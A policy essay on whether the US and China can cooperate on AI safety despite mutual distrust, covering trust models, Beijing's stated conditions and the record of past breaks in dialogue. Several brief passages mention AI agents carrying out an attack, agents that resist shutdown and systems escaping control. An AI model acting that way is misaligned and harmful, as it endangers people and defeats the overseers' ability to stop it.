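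A declared aim of regime change could also make cooperation look more dangerous to Chinese leaders, even if they thought the US no less honest than before. Suppose they came to believe that Washington would use leaked test results to weaken the Party as well as to gain an advantage in AI. If that lowered the payoff after a betrayal from 0 to −4, the trust needed for exchanges would rise from 0.67 to 0.86, and an official whose trust stayed at 0.7 would now refuse.

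### If Beijing already assumes the worst

Rush Doshi feared that a US aim of ending Party rule would leave Beijing with little reason for restraint, while others think Beijing already assumes the US has that aim. Given the numbers above, both could be right about different forms of cooperation. Declaring the aim does the most damage where trust is high enough to support ambitious cooperation before the declaration but not after it. With the payoffs above, exchanges would survive the declaration only if trust had started at about 0.86 or more.

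Offensive realists, who take the pessimistic argument furthest, hold that states can almost never be confident of one another's intentions and must therefore act as if their rivals were hostile. If Chinese leaders reason this way, they already have almost no trust in the United States, and a declared aim of regime change can hardly reduce it. This is the best reason to think that words matter little, but it also leaves little hope for deeper cooperation, because leaders who discount hostile words will probably discount friendly ones too.

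How much Beijing trusts Washington is unknown. Its agreement to an incident channel suggests it has some trust, and its requests for American assurances suggest it thought that trust could rise or fall. But the two governments have yet to announce any exchange of testing methods, so a US declaration now that it seeks regime change would mostly prevent future cooperation. That loss would be easy to miss because no existing programme would close.

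Even the incident channel could fail if its assumptions were wrong. A second, independent piece of equally hostile evidence would lower trust from 0.08 to about 0.03, below the 0.05 the channel needs. The channel may also be riskier than the table shows. A government could launch a cyberattack and use the channel to pass it off as an accident, which would delay the victim's response. If that danger lowered the payoff after a betrayal from 1.95 to 1, Chinese leaders would need trust of 0.5 before they relied on what they heard.

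### Cooperation for selfish reasons

In the 1990s Charles Glaser, a realist who disagrees with the offensive realists, described cooperation as a form of self-help, meaning that a state can cooperate for the sake of its own security. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) summarises this school as holding that a state unsure whether its rival is a threat may run less risk by trying cooperation than by refusing, because refusing guarantees a spiral of hostility even if the rival was harmless.

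Some warnings about AI would pass Glaser's test whatever Washington's aims were. For example, China would benefit from explaining that a cyberattack had been an accident, even if the United States had never shared anything. In the model, S would then be at least as high as P, and the trust needed would fall to zero.

Mearsheimer (2019), a leading offensive realist, objected that Glaser's theory is normative, meaning that it sets out what a sensible state should do and does not explain what leaders actually do. This is a serious objection here because a frightened government might not answer the phone even when answering would make it safer. But the objection does not show that cooperation is unwise, and officials who design an incident channel can try to make answering easy.

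A shared danger can also invite blackmail. Jervis noted that if a complete breakdown is the worst outcome for both players, the game becomes "Chicken", in which each has reason to give way if it expects the other to stand firm. He pointed to Charles de Gaulle, who successfully threatened to break up the European Common Market unless his partners met his demands. Either government could threaten to leave an AI agreement that both needed. Simple models of trust leave this out because their players can only cooperate or refuse, and cannot demand concessions.

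### Misreading and the repair of trust

Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish three ways a country may misjudge a rival. It may be unsure what the rival wants, mistaken about what the rival did, or unsure how the rival understood the first country's actions. In their example of Taiwan, the American and Chinese defence ministers each said at a 2022 security conference that their own country's position had not changed. China treated House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to the island as an escalation, while most Americans thought it fitted existing policy.

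In their model of repeated encounters, two well-meaning players eventually learn to cooperate if both can see when one has misread the other. If each misreading stays private, they can fall into a conflict that never ends. Suppose a president meant only to defeat the Party's strategy, but Beijing heard a threat to its rule and cancelled a meeting. An American official who did not know what Beijing had heard might take the cancellation as proof of bad faith. A channel for each government to explain how it had read the other's actions would therefore have some value even if neither reported any AI accidents.

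Jervis found a clear example of this failure of empathy in the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with Senator Tom Connally that a country with no aggressive plans had nothing to fear from the alliance, so a Soviet objection could only be evidence of such plans. American officials who thought of "victory" as purely defensive could make the same mistake about China.

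Trust can recover if a government does something that an untrustworthy one would lose too much by doing. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that such gestures can work when trustworthy states are more willing than others to take risks for cooperation. In the version that Yoder and Haynes tested, two trustworthy states can always reassure each other, however little trust they start with, if the stakes of their first deal are neither too low nor too high. At very low stakes, even an untrustworthy state will cooperate for a while, so the gesture proves little, and at very high stakes, a trustworthy state will not dare to make it.

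Yoder and Haynes tested this on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who played two rounds for small sums of money. Players knew the probability that their partner was trustworthy (one third, one half or two thirds), and the researchers varied the stakes of the first round. Medium stakes worked best, as Kydd had predicted. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative gestures at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. But when that probability was one third, pairs of trustworthy players still failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at medium stakes.

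The result suggests that trust is harder to rebuild than the theory implies, though students playing for a dollar are a poor substitute for Chinese leaders, who have advisers, intelligence services and far more to lose. It also exposes a weakness of the incident channel. The channel can survive a hostile declaration because the two governments give up so little to maintain it, but for the same reason its survival would do little to convince either of them that the other was trustworthy.

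### Promises that nobody can enforce

R. Harrison Wagner argued in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of relations between states. He wanted better models of how agreements are enforced when there is no authority above governments. Enforcement remains a problem even if each government knows exactly what the other wants today.

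*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) defines a commitment problem as a situation in which states cannot reach a bargain they would all prefer, because at least one would have an incentive to break it later. The paper uses this idea to explain why rational governments fight costly wars, but the same problem applies to cooperation on AI. If the two countries exchanged methods for testing advanced models, Washington might promise to use what it learned only for safety. No court could enforce that promise, and a president who had declared the aim of ending Communist Party rule would have a standing reason to break it once the information became useful against China.

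Beijing could not fully rely on American promises even if the president were honest because, as Jervis pointed out, leaders cannot bind their successors or even be sure they will not change their own minds. A declared aim of regime change makes the problem worse because it shows Beijing what a future American government might do with any advantage it gained. Inspections would help only partly, since they can reveal what a country is doing now but cannot guarantee its aims in ten years.

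Powell (2006) traced several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power. A country that expects to become much stronger cannot easily promise not to use its strength, and a country that expects to fall behind may prefer to act early. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to the period before one country builds artificial superintelligence, and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

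Beijing would therefore have the most reason to avoid agreements that required it to give something up now in return for American restraint later. A limit on development poses this problem, because a country that slowed its research for a year could not recover the year if its rival broke the agreement. An accident warning avoids much of the problem, because most of its benefit comes as soon as the other government receives it.

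### Caring about the gap

Governments may judge an agreement by what it does for their rival as well as for themselves, which political scientists call a concern for relative gains. A stated aim of victory makes this concern explicit, because victory requires the other side to do worse.

A simple way to include this concern is to subtract a share, r, of the rival's payoff from one's own. With the payoffs used above for exchanges (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0), mutual cooperation is worth 4−4r. Cheating a rival who cooperates is still worth 3, because the rival gets nothing and there is nothing to subtract. If r is below a quarter, a government still prefers to cooperate with an honest partner. Above a quarter, it would rather cheat, and the trust problem becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

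Cooperation can still survive if the two governments face the same choice repeatedly. At r = 0.5 the adjusted values of T, R and P are 3, 2 and 1, so the weight on the future must be at least 0.5, the same as in the first example. At r = 0.75 it must be at least 0.8. Cooperation becomes impossible only at r = 1, where a government counts every gain for its rival as an equal loss for itself, because mutual cooperation is then worth no more than mutual refusal. A declared aim of victory would probably raise r in both capitals, but not necessarily to 1, since even a president determined to win would have no interest in an AI accident that damaged both countries.

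Duncan Snidal reached a similar conclusion in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*. He found that a concern for relative gains does obstruct cooperation between two rivals, but matters much less if their original situation was not a prisoner's dilemma, and less still with more than two competitors. The AI race is close to the two-player case, which is a reason to be cautious about the prospects for cooperation. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 2013), Joseph Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. He also thought that Robert Powell's rival model left out other reasons why states might care about relative gains. The dispute matters for AI because two countries could exchange equal amounts of information and one could still benefit more, for instance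 if it was behind and learned how to catch up.

### The price that officials pay at home

All these calculations treat a country as a single decision-maker. Fearon set aside the possibility that leaders gain from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer from it, though he thought such domestic causes very important in practice. Jervis also mentioned that cooperation becomes harder when a foreign conflict brings benefits at home.

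A declared US aim of regime change would give officials in both countries personal reasons to avoid each other. A Chinese official who shared information with a government committed to overthrowing the Party could be suspected of disloyalty. An American official who negotiated an AI agreement with the Party could be accused of helping to keep it in power. Either might leave it to someone else to propose cooperation, even if they thought it would benefit their country.

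The trust formula can include this cost. If cooperating carries a political penalty of d, whatever the rival does, the trust needed becomes

p ≥ ((P−S)+d)/((P−S)+(R−T)).

With a penalty of d = 0.5, the trust needed for exchanges rises from 0.67 to 0.83. For the incident channel it rises from 0.05 to 0.52, because an official who had almost nothing to fear from betrayal now faces a penalty from colleagues. Even a penalty of 0.1 would raise the channel's threshold to 0.14, too high for the official whose trust had fallen to 0.08. If the penalty exceeded 1, the entire gain from working with an honest partner, no amount of trust would be enough.

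Modest cooperation requires little of either government, but it survives hostility only if it also carries little political risk for the people who run it. Governments can reduce that risk by giving the work to technical staff, keeping calls confidential, or making warnings a routine duty, so that no official has to choose to help an enemy. A president who announced an aim of victory could also state publicly that the incident channel would continue, which would give American officials political cover to use it. Chinese officials would need the same permission from Xi.

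## What Beijing asks for and why it keeps talking

Chinese leaders have publicly stated their terms for dealing with the United States several times since 2021, and each list has included respect for Communist Party rule. They have set further conditions for talks on AI. Washington had met only some of the terms when those talks opened in September 2026, so the unmet ones give a rough idea of what Beijing will do without.

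### Three bottom lines and four red lines

Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave Wendy Sherman three "bottom lines" when she visited Tianjin in July 2021, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021). The first was that the United States must not "challenge, slander or even attempt to subvert" China's socialist system. The second was that it must not obstruct China's development, and should lift its sanctions, high tariffs and "technology blockade" as soon as possible. The third was that it must not infringe China's sovereignty, which Wang said included Xinjiang, Tibet, Hong Kong and Taiwan.

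Five weeks later Wang applied the same thinking to climate change, a danger both countries shared. John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, wanted to keep it apart from the two governments' quarrels. Wang replied that the Americans hoped to make climate cooperation an oasis, but an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later turn to desert too. This is linkage, which means making cooperation on one issue depend on the other side's conduct on another. Beijing acted on it in 2022, when it broke off climate talks over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. AI is as much a shared danger as climate change, so Wang's argument would apply to it equally well.

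Xi Jinping restated the terms as "four red lines" at his last meeting with Biden, in Lima in November 2024. The foreign ministry listed them in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) as Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's "path and system", and its right to development. The ministry has also written that Xi set out the same four in Bali in 2022. In Lima, Xi named AI as one of the global challenges on which cooperation was crucial, and Biden repeated that he did not seek to change China's system. The two presidents' statement on keeping nuclear decisions in human hands came out of the same meeting.

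CFR's *Unpacking China's "Four Red Lines" and Its Warning to Trump*, written before Trump returned to office, interprets the line on China's system as a warning to his team not to seek regime change or try to separate the Party from the Chinese people. It cites Pompeo's 2020 speech and the essay by Pottinger and Gallagher as reasons for Xi's concern. It interprets the line on development as mainly about chip controls. It also argues that Beijing knew Washington would cross the lines and wanted a written record so it could blame the Americans when relations got worse.

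Later events partly support this interpretation. The Biden administration tightened chip controls again a month after Lima, and China did not give up on cooperation as a result. Yet Chinese officials kept repeating the list when relations were improving. Ambassador Xie Feng recited it to American and Chinese businesspeople days after Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, in autumn 2025, according to McCarthy's *China warns Taiwan and human rights remain among its 'red lines'*. The Chinese embassy in Washington posted it as a graphic on 12 May 2026, just before the summit that agreed to open AI talks, according to NDTV's *Beijing sets four red lines for China-US talks during Trump's visit* (2026). Beijing would have had little need to repeat the list to a friendly president if it had wanted only a record to use in a quarrel.

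### Peaceful evolution and colour revolutions

The Party fears that it could be overthrown without an invasion. In the 1950s US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said he hoped communist countries would change peacefully from within, and Mao Zedong circulated Dulles's speeches to colleagues as a warning. Chinese communists have called this danger "peaceful evolution" ever since. In November 1989, months after the army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square, Deng Xiaoping accused Western countries of waging a world war without gunsmoke through peaceful evolution.

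Fear of "colour revolutions" is a newer version of the same concern. The name comes from the mass protests that removed governments in Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005. Chinese officials blame those protests largely on Western money and encouragement. In 2022 Xi urged the other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security group, to guard against foreign attempts to start more colour revolutions.

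The Party fears subversion through ordinary contacts between countries, such as foreign funding, news media and academic exchanges. If the US declared that it sought regime change, that would complicate any cooperation in which people meet. A Chinese security official who had just heard the US president call for the end of Party rule would have grounds to wonder whether a visiting specialist in AI testing had another purpose.

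This fear now extends to AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that hostile forces could use AI to invent political rumours and stir up confrontation. He called this a form of cognitive warfare that directly threatened China's political and ideological security (Samm Sacks, *What the west gets wrong about AI safety in China*, 2026). Since 2023 Chinese rules have required public generative AI products to uphold "core socialist values", and official reviews exist mainly to check that models comply with censorship.

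In China, "AI safety" covers the survival of the regime as well as accidents and weapons. Under current American policy, negotiators can leave regime survival out of the talks. If Washington declared regime change its aim, Chinese officials might insist on discussing American use of AI to influence Chinese citizens, and the United States would find it hard to promise not to do this.

### What happened in Geneva

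The first official talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, went badly. The Economist's *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that the United States sent senior security officials and technical experts, while China sent political officials, who refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its controls on advanced chips.

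Records from the time do not fully match this. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator in the Chinese delegation, alongside diplomats and a Party foreign affairs office. The ministries and the regulator employ people who know the subject, though the list does not show who attended for them or who spoke. *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, an Associated Press report carried by PBS, says that China protested American restrictions, the United States complained about China's misuse of AI, and both governments acknowledged the technology's risks.

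Chinese officials certainly raised chip controls, but it is less clear whether they made lifting them a formal condition, since that account rests on unnamed people speaking two years later. The demand had no prospect of success. A US official had said beforehand that policies to protect American technology were "not up for negotiation", according to the South China Morning Post (2024).

The two governments held no other official session on AI for more than two years. But Xi agreed to the nuclear statement only six months after Geneva, while the chip controls were still in force. Beijing could apparently accept a principle that required it to give up nothing while withholding the regular talks that Washington wanted.

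### The terms of August 2026

On 30 August 2026, three weeks before the New York session, Yuyuan Tantian published a new set of terms. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) says the account frequently signals official thinking. Yuyuan Tantian demanded that the United States prove its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" discussions. It also called for all the participants to jointly draw a clear line between real security threats and "mere technological competition".

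Both demands concern who decides what is dangerous. If Washington alone decided, it could classify a Chinese company's success as a security threat and justify new restrictions. An audit rule that covered only Chinese models would have much the same effect. The post singled out Anthropic, which had blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025 on national security grounds.

Some Chinese researchers share this suspicion of American companies. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post that went viral in September, in which Liu Shengyu of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek wrote that he feared a few firms would keep the best AI for a tiny minority. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it. To someone with this fear, an American proposal to restrict advanced AI for safety can look like a plan to bring that future about.

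### What Beijing did without

When the AI dialogue opened on 20 September, chip controls were still in place and there was no sign that Washington had met the demands in the August post. The table compares Beijing's main conditions with the situation at the time.

| Condition | When Beijing stated it | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt to change China's system | 2021, 2022, 2024 and May 2026 | Met on paper: the Pentagon had written that its goal did not require regime change |
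| An end to technology restrictions | 2021, and reportedly at Geneva in 2024 | Not met, though Washington had eased them |
| Equal safety, disclosure and audit rules for US companies | August 2026 | No sign that Washington had met it |
| Better relations overall | 2021, in Wang's remark to Kerry | Largely met, through the trade truce and two state visits |

Beijing therefore set aside its demands about technology and American companies. It can say it never dropped the August terms, because they applied only to "substantive" discussions and one introductory session might not count as one. But by the autumn Yuyuan Tantian itself was suggesting practical topics for the November session.

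Washington had also made some concessions on chips. It had agreed to forgo new export controls aimed specifically at Chinese entities, Foreign Affairs reported in May 2026. By November it had gone more than a year without adding a Chinese company to the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, the longest pause since 2008, according to another Foreign Affairs article. It had also allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. So the September talks show that Beijing will accept a partial easing, but not that it would hold talks while Washington was adding new controls every few months.

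China approved no purchases of H200 chips during Trump's visit in May, and only later let several large technology companies buy limited quantities (Hass 2026, *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump*). Chinese leaders want to be free of American restrictions, but they also want to stop depending on American chips, so an offer of more chips may secure less cooperation than American negotiators expect.

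Chinese officials have used softer language since the New York session. In remarks on the AI talks that Xinhua reported on 29 September, Guo Jiakun did not mention chips and called the talks integral to a wider relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Xie Feng told Newsweek that the two countries should install "guardrails and brakes" together and warned Washington against an "iron curtain" around AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026). He argued against technology restrictions on safety grounds. He pointed out that Hugging Face had used an open Chinese model to help stop an attack by OpenAI's agents, and concluded that decoupling was itself a danger.

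The condition about China's political system is different, because Beijing has not had to decide whether to drop that condition. Hass observes that the Trump administration does not champion democracy or human rights in China or press Beijing to reform its government. Beijing can also wait for a better offer on chips, but it has no room to compromise on whether the Party should exist. Its decision to negotiate with chip controls in place is therefore poor evidence that it would negotiate with a US government that wanted to end Party rule.

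### What Chinese experts advise

Chinese distrust makes ambitious agreements harder to reach. Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. He linked this to the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century, which have left officials wary of any deal that might lock the country into second place. Some in China also suspect that American requests for safety data are a trick to get technical secrets. This suspicion is hard to dispel because data used to monitor a model's safety can also help to develop it.

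Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026) that in Western thinking governments can build trust gradually through rules and openness, whereas Chinese diplomats more often see trust as a precondition for cooperation. On this view, cooperating with a deeply distrusted government in a sensitive field carries more risk than benefit. If Xiao is right, a declared aim of regime change would do more harm than the trust models suggest, because China would refuse even the small first steps that might rebuild trust.

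Xiao does not think Beijing should apply this rule strictly to AI. Xiao recommends limited cooperation to build a shared understanding of risk, without waiting for trust, because a system that escaped control could cross borders. This cooperation would include accident reports, crisis communication, and technical talks on misuse. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao argues that AI makes such contact more urgent because a government may be unable to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack and may have very little time to decide.

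The practical requests in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) are modest. Xiao asks the two governments to avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue, to stop treating every AI development as part of their rivalry, and to let scientists meet without fear for their careers or future visas. As a first step, agencies in each country could name emergency contact points. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda, which has left the Americans to propose most of the topics.

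Chinese academics who write in English for foreign readers rarely stray far from official policy, so these requests probably resemble what Beijing would accept. None of them requires Washington to lift existing chip controls. But one of Xiao's three requests is that Washington stop describing AI as part of the rivalry, and a president who announced a policy of victory or regime change could hardly do that.

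### Is Beijing's concern about AI genuine?

Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, told The Economist that China's stated worries about AI safety are performative and meant "to make the Americans look bad". Some evidence supports him. Chinese diplomats have proposed a United Nations body for AI and even floated a pause in development, but China has resisted detailed discussions with the United States. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, the accompanying documents omitted safeguards that are common in American laboratories. And Beijing dismissed as "fearmongering" the September calls by American AI leaders to slow development, as Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

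China's conduct at home is harder to explain as a show for foreigners, because a government that cared only about embarrassing Washington would not need to burden its own firms. Sacks describes a September 2026 report linked to the country's internet regulator that covers dangers ranging from attacks on power and transport to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI. The report recommends testing systems before release and monitoring them afterwards. China's main standards body has published a safety framework that addresses AI agents that resist being shut down. Some companies found new rules on companion chatbots so demanding that they withdrew products from app stores.

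One of the four parts of Xi's speech at a Shanghai AI conference in July was about safety. He called for early warning and emergency response systems and for AI that stays under human control. Speeches commit the government to little, but Chinese officials usually take their priorities from Xi's, so this one probably affects what ministries work on.

Still, Beijing can worry about AI without wanting American help. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a widespread belief in China that the state could deal with a rogue system by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and detaining the people responsible. If officials believe this, they have little reason to ask Washington how to control Chinese models.

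This confidence has a gap, however, because Chinese police cannot enter an American data centre. If an American model attacked Chinese hospitals, the quickest way to stop it might be through the company that ran it, and for that Beijing would need someone in Washington to call. Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, told an audience at the US Capitol in April 2026, "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe." This motive would survive a US declaration that it sought regime change, but it is a much stronger reason for an incident channel than for inspections or limits on development.

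### Status, relief and time

China also gains standing from the talks. Karman Lucero argued in Project Syndicate in 2024 that each government wanted the rest of the world to see it talking to the other. An American official said before the Geneva talks that engaging seriously with China would make the US approach to AI more credible abroad. Beijing also benefits from meeting the United States as an equal. China would keep some of this benefit even after a hostile American declaration, because it could keep offering talks and let Washington take the blame for refusing. But a government can look responsible just by attending meetings, whether or not they achieve anything.

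Relief from American pressure is a more material motive. According to a Wall Street Journal analysis carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima in May 2026, Xi wanted to lock Trump into a public commitment to restraint, with no surprise tariffs or sudden sanctions. Regular AI meetings help with this if both governments accept that new sanctions just before a session would spoil it, because frequent sessions then leave fewer convenient times to impose them. A president who meant to weaken the Party would presumably impose them anyway, and Beijing would lose this reason for talking.

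Hass thinks that Beijing mainly wants to gain time. He says Chinese leaders are working out how little they can concede in return for calm while they become less dependent on the United States. In his account, they give less weight to Trump's compliments than to documents such as his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Hass supports the view that Beijing already assumes a good deal of hostility, but he also shows that this assumption has not stopped Beijing from talking.

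War on the Rocks reaches a similar conclusion from a report by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Ministry of State Security think tank. It takes the report to mean that China obtained the present calm through struggle, and that struggle produces cooperation on terms that favour Beijing. If Chinese leaders accept this theory, they might respond to a declared US aim of regime change with pressure, such as limits on rare earth exports, and expect Washington to resume negotiations. Many in Beijing believe that such limits forced Trump to retreat in the 2025 trade war.

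### Preparing for the next president

The fullest account of Beijing's expectations is *China Is Preparing for the End of Detente* (2026), by Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, published in Foreign Affairs on 25 November. Chinese officials publicly credit the thaw to their country's new strength, which they say means each economy can now do the other unacceptable harm. Sun reports that many Chinese foreign policy experts privately credit Trump. They point out that he was already easing pressure on China before the trade war escalated, which the official explanation cannot account for. They expect the next president to return to open rivalry, and the Democrats' victory in the November midterms has made them gloomier, because many think Democrats care more about ideology.

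According to Sun, Beijing is responding by cooperating more while it can. It wants to secure trade deals, make limits on arms sales to Taiwan seem normal, and win over American opinion. In September Xi invited 100,000 young Americans to visit or study in China over five years, according to UDN's summary of the article. Sun argues that Beijing cares more about the label "constructive strategic stability" than about any working-level agreement, because it hopes the label will gradually change how Washington thinks about China. Even if rivalry returns in 2029, China would start from a better position than without the thaw.

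Sun relies largely on private conversations, and foreign policy experts do not decide policy in China. But Hass independently found that Beijing also doubts Trump's approach will last, and China's cautious behaviour fits both accounts.

These experts expect a return to the strategic competition of Trump's first term and Biden's presidency. Even while competing with China, Biden promised not to try to change its system, so a president who declared regime change a US aim would go beyond what Beijing is preparing for. Beijing's apparent readiness for a worse relationship is therefore weak evidence of how it would react to such a declaration.

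Beijing's preparations could still help AI cooperation last. Sun writes that China wants practical achievements that future American leaders may wish to keep. An incident channel that had already helped contain a real accident would be one, and officials in both capitals could cite that record to defend it. If the channel had been agreed but never used by the time Trump left office in January 2029, a hostile successor could abandon it without visible loss.

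## When Washington and Beijing have cut off cooperation

Since 1995, China has suspended parts of its official dialogue with the United States at least six times, for months at a time. Five of the suspensions were over Taiwan, and the other followed NATO's bombing of a Chinese embassy. Washington has broken off contacts too, and Congress has passed laws restricting what American agencies may do with China. The two governments kept some links open in all of these disputes.

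| Break | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | How long it lasted | What restored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | US visa for Taiwan's president | Defence visits; talks on missiles and nuclear cooperation | Trade; joint mapping; a meeting of presidents | About 18 months | The presidents' meeting, then US restraint over sanctions |
| 1999–2000 | Bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade | Military, arms control and human rights talks | Trade; a visit on air traffic control | 8 months (military), 14 months (arms control) | Compensation, and China's interest in trade |
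| 2001–02 | Collision of US and Chinese military aircraft | Most military contacts, on Washington's decision | Trade; presidents' meetings | About 20 months; over 4 years for full contacts | Visits by leaders and defence chiefs |
| 2008–09 | Arms sales to Taiwan | Some military exchanges | Anti-piracy work off Somalia | About 5 months | Repeated American approaches |
| 2010 | Arms sales to Taiwan | Most military exchanges | Economic and maritime safety talks | About 11 months | Preparations for a Chinese state visit |
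| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Eight kinds of talks and cooperation | Trade; audit inspections; a presidents' meeting | 3 months (climate) to 25 months (regional commanders) | Summits in Bali and California |
| 2023 | Chinese balloon over the United States | A visit by the US secretary of state; a call between defence chiefs | Meetings in other countries | Over 4 months | The postponed visit |
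| 2024 | Arms sales to Taiwan | Nuclear arms control talks | Summits; most military talks | Unresolved when Biden left office | Nothing by then |
| 2025–26 | Arms sales to Taiwan | Reportedly, approval of one Pentagon visit | Summits; trade and AI talks | Unclear | Unclear; Washington held back a second arms package |

### Taiwan, Belgrade and an aircraft collision

The 1995 dispute began on 22 May, when President Bill Clinton approved a visa for Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, to attend a reunion at Cornell University. China's air force commander cut short a tour of the United States the same day. Within a week, China's defence minister had postponed his visit and Beijing had put off talks on nuclear cooperation and missile technology, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *China Halts Talks With U.S. Over Taiwan Dispute*. In June, Beijing withdrew its ambassador.

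Western diplomats in Beijing thought this "relatively mild retaliation", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A Class Reunion That Might Shake US Ties With China*. The Chinese military then fired missiles towards waters near Taiwan in July 1995 and again in March 1996, when the United States sent two aircraft carriers to the area. Yet Clinton and China's leader, Jiang Zemin, met in New York in October 1995, and some practical work continued. Kan's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2014), a history compiled for Congress, records that staff from the US military's mapping agency arrived in China on 5 April 1996, 11 days after the Chinese exercises ended. A second team spent over two weeks there in May on a joint survey.

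By the middle of 1996 both governments were trying to repair relations. American officials decided several times not to impose sanctions over Chinese arms sales and copyright violations, and Beijing toned down its language, as Dumbaugh recounts in *China-U.S. Relations* (2000). The Chinese defence minister finally made his visit in December.

In May 1999 American-led NATO forces bombed China's embassy in Belgrade during the war over Kosovo, killing three people. Clinton apologised for what he called a mistake, but many Chinese believed it was deliberate. Beijing halted talks on military affairs, arms control and human rights. But a Chinese delegation that included military officers still arrived in the United States two days after the bombing to discuss air traffic control. It toured an air force base in California the following week.

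Beijing said it would not resume full exchanges until it received a "satisfactory accounting" of the attack. It had in effect dropped this demand by April 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., China Quietly Rekindle Key Discussions*. Washington had paid compensation for the casualties, and a settlement over damaged diplomatic buildings had removed what Brookings called the last persistent obstacle to talks. China also needed American support to gain normal trade status and join the World Trade Organization.

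The talks resumed at different times, and the human rights dialogue, which Beijing liked least, took the longest. Senior military officials met in January 2000, and formal arms control talks restarted in July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-China Arms Talks Resume*. Clinton was still pressing Jiang to revive the human rights dialogue late that year, and Jiang apparently agreed, according to Pacific Forum (2018), a research institute in Hawaii.

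Washington cut back military contacts with China in 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea on 1 April. The American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on China's Hainan Island, where the Chinese military held them for 11 days. The Pentagon drafted a memo suspending contacts, but the White House objected, so Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld instead approved them one at a time. Regular defence talks resumed late in 2002, but Rumsfeld did not visit China until October 2005.

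Governments set up emergency lines for accidents like this collision, but in the first hours neither the Chinese foreign ministry nor the Chinese military would answer or return the US ambassador's calls. The ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers. The two presidents already had a hotline, and their armed forces had signed an agreement on safety at sea in 1998. Kan notes, however, that the agreement only arranged meetings and contained no rules for communicating in a crisis. An AI incident channel that neither side is obliged to answer could fail in the same way.

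### From arms sales to Pelosi's visit

China suspended military exchanges after the Bush administration told Congress of arms sales to Taiwan in October 2008, and again after the Obama administration did so in January 2010. Neither break was complete. The two navies coordinated patrols against pirates off Somalia in January 2009, midway through the first. During the second, the American commander in the Pacific attended security and economic talks in Beijing, and officers from both countries discussed safety at sea. Defence Secretary Robert Gates had expected to visit in 2010 but had to wait until January 2011. The Chinese invited him then partly to improve the atmosphere for President Hu Jintao's state visit to Washington the same month.

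The broadest suspension came in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. CGTN (2022), a Chinese state broadcaster, listed eight measures. Beijing cancelled talks between regional military commanders, annual defence policy talks, and meetings on safety at sea. It suspended climate talks and cooperation on drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal immigrants.

Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed to restart the climate talks when they met in Bali that November. They agreed to resume military talks and counternarcotics work only at their summit in California a year later. Defence officials met in January 2024 and naval officers in April, but the regional commanders did not speak until September.

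One agreement from this period matters for AI because it involved inspection. Three weeks after announcing the eight measures, Beijing agreed to let American inspectors examine the audit records of Chinese companies listed on US stock exchanges. It had resisted this for more than a decade, but Congress had passed a law that would have forced about 200 Chinese companies off those exchanges if it kept refusing. By December the American regulator reported that it had obtained full access. China accepted foreign inspection during one of its worst quarrels with Washington, when refusing would have been expensive. However, audit records are much less sensitive than the inside of an AI laboratory, and the inspections were not seen as an attempt to bring down the Party.

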